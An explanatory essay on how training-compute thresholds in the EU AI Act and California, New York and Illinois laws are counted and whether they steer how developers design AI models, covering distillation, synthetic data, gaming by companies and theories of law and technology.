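# Do compute thresholds shape AI technology? Regulators' influence on how AI is built

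## Training compute and the laws that count it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, fixed in a law or an official guideline, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence model takes on legal duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use such thresholds. Lawmakers adopted them to single out the most capable models and leave smaller ones alone. But engineers can look up the threshold before they start work, so it could also affect what they build. Some people think it does, and that policymakers therefore share responsibility for the design of the technology. Others think the threshold only sorts models that developers would have built anyway, or that methods change for reasons unrelated to the law and lawmakers respond afterward. The answer depends on what the laws count and what a developer has to do after crossing the threshold.

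### How to count a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text in fragments called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction a little better. All of this is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second.

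For a language model the usual estimate is a single product:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a signal by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. To learn from the error, it then works backwards through the model, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, but these usually add little for large models.

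DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token through only a few of its specialised blocks. Only the parameters in use require arithmetic. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much.

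The EU's main threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of that amount and training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that amount, although V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Both are well below the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 depends on which parameters are counted. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

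A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak the chips reached. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format Meta used, and put the share reached at around 40 percent. That gives roughly 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15 percent above the estimate from parameters and tokens. The annex to the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for its AI law provides for both methods, under the names "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". The choice of method could decide the legal status of a model just under the threshold, though a 15 percent difference hardly matters for a model at four times the threshold.

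### Why lawmakers count compute

A model's ability roughly increases with the compute used to train it. From 2020 onwards, researchers at OpenAI, and later at DeepMind, trained many models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided that parameters and data grow together. Lower error has mostly meant better performance on practical tasks, though the improvement is much less smooth. Each curve applies to one family of methods. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, released five months apart, have similar ability but differ widely in training compute, which the laws count.

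Regulators also have an administrative reason to use compute. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definition of a frontier model, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Compute does well on the first two criteria and tolerably on the third, since chips and electricity leave traces. A test of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. But knowing in advance that the law will apply also lets a developer plan around the threshold, and the suspicion that thresholds influence design rests largely on this advance knowledge.

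Post-training and inference also use compute, which complicates the measure. Post-training is any training after the first large run on general text, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it answers. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, since there is no learning step, so a thousand-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. If a model of that size reasons for 50,000 tokens before it replies, it uses about fifty times as much inference compute and may give a much better answer, but its training compute doesn't change.

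### The rules in force, and one that is gone

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the template for the American laws. Companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the finished parameters, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but all three state laws reuse its 10^26 threshold and its wording.

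The EU's AI Act has two thresholds. The lower one determines whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model. The Act gives no figure for it, but the European Commission's guidelines require more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The guidelines' annex illustrates the figure with models of about one billion parameters. By the formula above, a model of that size would need some 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so the threshold covers many models that are not considered large today. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

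Article 51(2) of the Act sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. However, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may put a model in the category even if its training compute is below the threshold. A company that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the category would therefore improve its chances but could not be certain of staying out.

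According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, and even then its duties are limited to the modification. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for other models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. These thresholds are high. A third of 10^25 is about the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch, and a third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Most fine-tuning therefore stays below them, as the Commission intends.

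The EU amended the Act in 2026 but seems to have kept these numbers unchanged. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, mainly postpones the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) both report that the duties for general-purpose models continue without delay, and neither mentions a new compute figure. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which does not require passing a new law.

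California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a firmer threshold. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, one with general abilities and wide training data) trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run for which it intends to use that much compute. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

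The heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute, and apply only to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A start-up could therefore train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and have to file little more than the short report, while a company of Google's size training the same model would have to meet all of these duties.

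Amendments weakened the bill before it became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that they raised the revenue test from $100 million, dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation who the law covers. The Department of Technology now recommends changes each year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but changing the threshold takes a vote of the legislature, unlike in the EU.

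New York adopted nearly the same text as California, but only after amending its first version. Governor Hochul signed that version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 10^26 definition and the $500 million test in the official text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match California's almost word for word. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

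Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The audits and the risk framework start in January 2028. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

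| Rule | Number | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Training a model above the line, or planning to | Report training, security measures and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, from Commission guidelines | Compute, plus ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In application since August 2025 |
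| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Compute alone creates a presumption, which the developer may contest | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In application since August 2025; no delay under the 2026 amendment |
| EU guideline on modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | Compute spent on the modification | Provider duties, for the modification only | In use |
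| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Compute; heavier duties also need revenue above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a risk framework and risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, with 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

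The laws set similar thresholds but differ somewhat in what they count. Under a recital of the EU Act, the total includes all computing meant to improve a model before its release, such as using one model to generate synthetic training data for another. The state laws list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but do not mention synthetic data. None of the laws count inference for ordinary users. Inference would therefore give a developer the most room to increase a model's ability without adding to its legal training compute, but developers also have commercial reasons to shift computing to inference, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

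The rules also bind the same parties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. If the present thresholds influence design, they do so through the decisions of the few companies that train very large models.

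### Thresholds, caps and chip limits

Under every rule in the table, a developer that meets its duties may train a model of any size. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a permit, because a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs. Public debate often confuses such thresholds with two other instruments that work differently.

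A compute cap is a limit on compute that a developer may not exceed, or may exceed only with permission. California may gain the power to set this kind of limit. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that include authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that the state could limit how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AIs. Such a limit, which is not yet law, would restrict one use of compute regardless of the size of any single training run.

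Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China, largely according to the chips' speed. These controls set no threshold for training compute. A company with fewer or slower chips has less compute for training, post-training and inference, but it may still train a model above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP if it runs them for long enough.

A developer near a threshold weighs the value of a larger model against the reports, audits and legal risk that come with crossing it. Under a cap, the developer may not have the option of accepting those burdens, so it must get more out of the permitted compute, obtain an exemption or break the law. A chip shortage forces companies to economize on compute even if they know nothing about the AI Act.

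Evidence about one kind of compute rule does not automatically apply to the others. If a Chinese laboratory finds a more efficient design because it cannot buy enough chips, that is evidence about the effects of scarcity. An American laboratory that has plenty of chips but must write a transparency report is in a different position. Similarly, a prohibition at 10^26 operations would not be harmless or useless merely because nobody keeps a training run below that level to avoid a report. Applying a finding from one rule to another requires showing that developers faced comparable burdens and had comparable ways around the rule.

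## The case that regulators help design AI

The argument that regulators help design AI begins with measurement. A law that covers only some models needs a test that companies can apply themselves to tell which models are covered. The European Commission concluded that it could not list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, because models and their uses vary too much. It chose training compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, though it describes compute in its guidelines as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

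Once duties depend on training compute, using more of it can cost a developer more than the chips and electricity. A developer that goes from just below 10^25 FLOP to just above it takes on all the EU's systemic-risk duties at once, while training well beyond the threshold adds no further category of duties. Economists call such a jump in cost a notch. Improvements to a model that don't add to the compute count avoid the notch. For a developer near the threshold, such improvements become cheaper relative to training compute, even if their own price stays the same, so some developers will shift their effort towards them.

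Later work builds on the methods developers choose. Engineers write software for a method, publish papers about it and hire people who know it, and competitors copy it. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, note that other developers adopted techniques that DeepSeek had used, such as V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses specialised blocks. DeepSeek may not have chosen these techniques because of a legal threshold, but if a threshold did sway such a choice, the threshold could also affect developers that never came near it.

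### What a training threshold favours

Better data is the simplest substitute for training compute. Developers can improve a model without extra training operations by removing duplicates and errors from the training text, or by paying experts to write out solutions to hard problems. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out that data written by people uses no compute but costs more than model-generated data, which uses a lot, so a compute threshold favours human-written data. They recommend a separate threshold for development cost, so that a company cannot escape regulation by swapping one kind of data for the other.

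Small specialised models need less compute, and in the EU they may fall outside the rules for general-purpose models whatever their training compute. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the lower threshold, that does not count as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A developer could also combine several small models and let software pass each task to the most suitable one. Meyers and colleagues expect this approach to achieve general-purpose abilities. The guidelines add up training compute when a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, but they have no such rule for separate models that work together.

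In distillation, developers train a small "student" model, usually on text generated by a larger "teacher" model. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. A threshold favours distillation more if it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher.

Compute thresholds exclude inference compute, and Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that models increasingly gain ability from it. A company could therefore stay under a threshold by moving compute from training to inference, but it pays for training once and for inference every time someone asks a question. If a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters reasons for 50,000 tokens per answer, 2.7 billion answers use as much compute as a training run at the EU threshold. For a popular service, avoiding the legal duties this way could cost far more than complying with them.

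### Theories of law and technology

The idea that law and technology shape each other is much older than compute thresholds. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, calls it co-production. She argues that societies develop their knowledge of the world and their views of how to order it at the same time. *Co-production* adds that technological artifacts often evolve together with institutions. *States of Knowledge* (2004), a collection she edited, applies the idea to science, describing scientific knowledge as dependent on institutions and social identities that in turn depend on it.

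The EU based its lower threshold for regulating future models on existing ones, so in this case the technology influenced the law. In April 2025, the European Commission's AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), citing four models, most of them with about a billion parameters. The Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, used eight models and set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission changed its examples because it had decided that models built by universities and research non-profits were not representative of what the law should cover, and this change raised the threshold tenfold.

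Co-design usually means that several parties knowingly work on a design together, whereas a legislator can take part in co-production without any plan for the technology. The theory also offers little support for the idea that a law alone determines a design. According to a blog summary of Jasanoff's work, *The co-production of knowledge* (2011), one of the theory's aims is to counter linear, single-cause accounts of scientific progress.

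The social shaping of technology, a research tradition named after a 1985 collection edited by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, makes a more directly causal claim, that engineers repeatedly choose between several workable designs and that prices, laws and institutions affect their choices. It opposes technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. The argument about thresholds depends on AI developers having such choices. If a larger training run were the only way to a better model, a threshold could delay the model or make it more expensive, but it could not steer developers towards a different design. Developers do have alternatives, because better data, distillation and longer reasoning can all raise performance.

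David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology early on, but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Lawmakers therefore acted early enough to have some influence, but before they could see how much ability would come from inference, which their threshold does not count.

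Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. The EU threshold meets that standard better than the American ones because the Commission can change it without a new law.

These theories support the weak claim that law is one of many influences on AI design, alongside chip prices, competition and customers' demands. This is hard to deny for any law that companies consider when they plan a model. The strong claim is that a threshold determines the architecture or scale of models, so that without it developers would have built something recognisably different. That claim needs much more evidence than the use of substitutes for training compute. Meyers and colleagues report that many companies already rely on distillation, curated data and reinforcement learning, but they explain this mainly by the enormous cost of training large models and the scarcity of profits. A company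 that wants to save money would make many of the same choices without any threshold.

### What belongs in the count

The legal effect of a threshold such as 10^25 operations depends on which operations a developer must count. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting them. The central one is to count all the compute a developer uses to develop the finished system, because each omission lets companies hide part of the work. They make exceptions for resources that others have released openly and for work that only reduces risks to society. The EU's draft and final guidelines set different boundaries for what counts.

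| Compute spent on | EU draft, April 2025 | EU guidelines, July 2025 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, with estimates allowed | Counted, including discarded samples | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No separate rule | Not counted | Not counted, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
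| Training a parent model for distillation | Not mentioned | Not counted | Counted, unless it is an existing open model |
| Fine-tuning only for safety | No exception for safety | Counted, because it changes the parameters | Not counted |

The treatment of parent models makes the largest difference. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model, and the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, like Llama 3.1 405B. The total is 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the teacher is included, more than four times the EU threshold of 10^25, but only half the threshold if it is not. The rule changes the count by a factor of almost nine, nearly as much as moving the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would.

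Casper and colleagues call the omission of teacher models the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1. They read the Commission's draft as including teacher models, but the final guidelines explicitly exclude them.

Another provision narrows the loophole. Meyers and colleagues read the guidelines as treating a distilled version made by the original developer as the same model, so the original's duties would carry over. This does not apply when another company does the distilling, so the rule gives those models the clearest advantage.

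The guidelines also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, 2 percent of the compute used to train Llama. But developers often generate many answers and keep the best. If they keep one token in ten, producing a trillion tokens of training data takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is most of the way to the threshold before the student model's training starts. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to filter less heavily and use smaller teachers.

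A developer can also publish the synthetic data, after which the guidelines no longer require it to count the compute used to generate the data. This could encourage companies to share data they would otherwise have kept secret, but it could also let them avoid the threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count open resources if the same developer released them shortly before starting on the model, for example within six months. The EU guidelines contain no such condition for data.

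The EU's compute count for the 10^25 threshold would seem to include the many failed attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning, since they contribute to its abilities. But it excludes the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. A developer could therefore invest in better scoring to get more from each attempt.

Some of the rules are directly relevant to architecture. The guidelines count the operations a training run performs, so a mixture-of-experts model can store far more parameters than a model with the same legal compute that uses all its parameters for every token. By contrast, arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers saves chip time and energy but doesn't lower legal compute, because each operation still counts in full.

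Industry lobbied over these details. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepted compute as a practical measure for now. But it asked the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 and leave out synthetic data, arguing that companies cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part of a synthetic dataset that ends up in training. The Commission kept synthetic data in the count, with the exception for public data. It also exempted failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

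The paper also criticized a proposal in the draft to add a modifier's compute to that of the original model. A small company that made a minor safety improvement to a model just below 10^25 FLOP could then have pushed it over the threshold and become responsible for a model with systemic risk. The paper warned that companies might skip such improvements. The paper's writers had an interest in lighter rules, and the problem would arise only for models very close to the threshold. But officials received the warning while they could still change the text. Officials who choose a counting rule after hearing how it could change models share some responsibility if it does, even if they only wanted a convenient measure.

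### The same premise, the opposite advice

Some critics agree that technical thresholds influence design and conclude that lawmakers should avoid them. They defend technology-neutral rules, which specify a use or an effect but not the technical means. Meyers and colleagues, whose project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, distinguish three meanings of neutrality: treating equivalent technologies alike, writing laws that remain usable as technology changes, and not steering the path of innovation. They think classifying models by a single technical number departs from this principle and encourages companies to game that number.

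*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that rules tied to a technology give companies a reason to design products that fall just outside them. It cites EU rules on genetically modified crops and borrows legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for designs that comply with a rule's text but defeat its purpose. It recommends regulating uses and impacts instead.

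The disagreement with defenders of deliberate influence is partly about whether neutrality is possible. Meyers and colleagues suggest replacing compute with the number of users, which they consider neutral and harder to game. But a rule that doesn't specify technical means can still make some products more expensive than others. A threshold based on users would favour powerful models that a company uses only internally or sells to a few large customers. It would also give no warning before training, since nobody can count users before release.

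Neutral rules also run into Collingridge's problem, because a rule against harmful effects may come too late if the effects become visible only after wide adoption. Wang and colleagues accept this for catastrophic risks. They would allow technical measures such as compute thresholds if a neutral rule is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the harms. Meyers and colleagues concede that the EU threshold helped start enforcement, though they expect it to matter less as the AI Office gains experience. Under both positions, lawmakers should justify their influence on design. This seems right, because a lawmaker who believes a threshold is neutral has no reason to check what it favours.

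### Public compute

Governments can also influence design by supplying compute. California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and equitable AI and to widen access to compute. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the project depends on funding from the legislature. The European Union's AI Factories already give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers.

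Running a public compute cluster is closer to co-creation in the ordinary sense than setting a threshold is. Whoever runs the cluster must decide which projects get time on it, and therefore which designs get tried. The cluster could support research on interpretability, which studies how models work internally, or models for languages with few commercial customers. It can make such work possible for people who have no compute, whereas a threshold can make it relatively cheaper only for developers that already have large amounts.

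The influence depends on scale. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that peak, would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^26. It could support much university research but would have little direct effect on the largest models. Methods developed on it might still spread to larger companies, as DeepSeek's did.

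### What the view predicts

If thresholds influence the scale of models, training runs should cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, a pattern that economists call bunching. The bunching should appear after developers learned of the relevant rule and be strongest among those with the most to lose by crossing the threshold. In California, companies with revenues above $500 million have more reason to stay below the threshold than start-ups, whose duties are lighter. If the Commission raised the EU threshold to 10^26, the cluster just below 10^25 should disappear.

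If the threshold influenced methods, then after July 2025 companies that sell in the EU and train near the threshold should have made more use of other companies' teacher models and published more of their synthetic data than similar companies far from it. A general rise in distillation or inference compute would not be enough to show this influence, since lower costs would also explain it. For the same reason, the prediction fails if companies beyond the law's reach adopt the same methods at the same time and to the same extent.

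The strong claim requires these effects to be large. Developers would have to give up training runs they could afford and had good commercial reasons to carry out, or choose an architecture that makes sense only because of how compute is counted. If the leading companies instead train far above the thresholds and accept the duties, the strong claim is wrong for the models that matter most to the law. The weak claim could still be true, but only for the smaller number of developers for whom the duties outweigh the value of a larger model.

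## The case that thresholds sort models and leave their design alone

The most detailed defences of compute thresholds present them as a way to choose which models to examine, not as a way to influence how AI is built. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat a threshold as an initial filter that identifies the few models regulators should examine. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likewise call it a trigger for further scrutiny. On this view, developers build the models they would have built anyway, and some developers must then run tests and submit reports to the government.

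### A filter before the safety test

Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk because the two are linked only indirectly. Compute is related to prediction error, prediction error to ability, and ability to risk, and none of these relationships is exact. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That would be enough to choose models for a closer look but not to decide which are safe.

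Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, and that costly duties need a more precise one. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine the safeguards. The developer might have to secure the model tightly from the start, but could relax this if the tests found nothing dangerous. Heim and Koessler compare this with pollution control in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds that compute should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

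Without a way to filter models, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model or for none. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that testing every model would ruin many start-ups and produce thousands of evaluations of models that predictably pose no risk.

### What it costs to stay below the line

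Whether a compute threshold leaves design alone depends on how easily developers can stay under it. Heim and Koessler think developers would have to sacrifice capability to do so. With a given architecture and training method, less compute produces a weaker model, so a company that shrinks a training run to avoid the duties also reduces some of the risk that concerned the regulator. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate, because a company can make a model do badly on one test without making it less capable.

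A leading company planning a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut it by 98 percent to get below the EU threshold and by 80 percent to get below the American ones. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used for notable models grows about fourfold a year, so the 98 percent cut would undo almost three years of growth.

More efficient training methods are a less painful way to get under a threshold. Heim and Koessler consider gains in algorithmic efficiency natural progress rather than circumvention, and the potential savings support their view. They estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, a figure they call optimistic. At that price, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations costs about $350 million, and a method that needs 10 percent less compute saves about $35 million with or without a legal threshold.

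Near the threshold, however, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^25 saves only about $1.4 million in computing, so avoiding the legal duties could easily be a bigger reason to cut than saving money. The argument from natural progress is therefore strongest for the largest developers and weaker for those whose planned runs fall close to the threshold.

Two other properties make compute useful as a filter. Developers can estimate it in advance, so they can put security in place before there is a model to steal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that the burden on industry is small because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, perhaps once or twice a year each.

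Outside verification is weaker in practice than in theory. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could confirm a customer's total compute without seeing its data or architecture. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. This makes the threshold a less reliable filter, but it also reduces the pressure to change designs, since a company can more easily dispute what belongs in the count than rebuild its model. Pistillo and colleagues expect some creative accounting of this kind and mention proposals to also monitor compute use below the threshold.

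### Why steering would be a defect

People who want the law to guide AI development may welcome thresholds that affect design. Those who defend thresholds as a filter would see that effect as a failure, because the filter works only while compute tracks ability. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it, a problem social scientists call Goodhart's law.

Suppose two companies build equally capable models. One uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other uses 9 × 10^24 because its engineers reworked the training run to escape the EU duties. The regulator examines the first model and may never look at the second, although the risk is the same. The more developers do this, the less a regulator learns from the compute count. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulators who suspect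 such gaming would have to investigate training practices, which would burden both sides without a matching gain in safety.

### Safeguards against distortion

The gain from stopping just short of a threshold is roughly the cost of the duties multiplied by how much crossing the threshold raises the chance of facing them. If the threshold alone determines who faces the duties, that chance rises from 0 to 1, so the gain is roughly the full cost. Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to stop short by making that rise smaller or by making the duties cheaper to meet.

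The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not by itself decide which models face extra duties. Below it, the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act such as the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. It presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users. Only one of the criteria concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that the numerical thresholds miss. Above the compute threshold, a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk and is freed from the extra duties if it succeeds.

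If a provider just above the threshold had a 20 percent chance of winning such a challenge, and one just below it had a 30 percent chance of designation, the difference in their chances of being covered would fall from 1 to 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3), and the incentive to stop short would halve. These percentages are only illustrative. The real ones depend on the Commission, and a designation power it never used would not deter anyone from stopping short. Heim and Koessler also find it unclear what the Act means by capabilities or impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, which is the test for designation. California has less protection against stopping short, because its legislature removed the Attorney General's power to change who is covered. A company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations can be sure of staying outside California's law.

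California relies more on a revenue test, which spares smaller companies the heavier obligations, so a start-up has little reason to redesign a model to avoid the rest. The duties are also fairly light. In the frameworks CSIS compared, they mostly concern how a company tests and guards a model, and the company can still choose the model's size and architecture.

The EU's duties are heavier, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that its requirements to reduce risks and secure models may go further than a compute threshold alone can justify. They wanted the accompanying codes of practice to tie specific safeguards to test results. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. These fines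 are for breaking the rules, not for training a large model, but a company that doubts it can comply has more reason to keep its models below the threshold. The argument that thresholds only sort models would be weaker still if developers needed permission to cross them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes authorizing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier models.

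Regulators can also change the threshold, but it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Greater algorithmic efficiency makes a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but it also brings more small companies within reach of the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service by Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, recommends setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that would adjust automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Developers would find such a threshold harder to aim for, but it would also be harder for them to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

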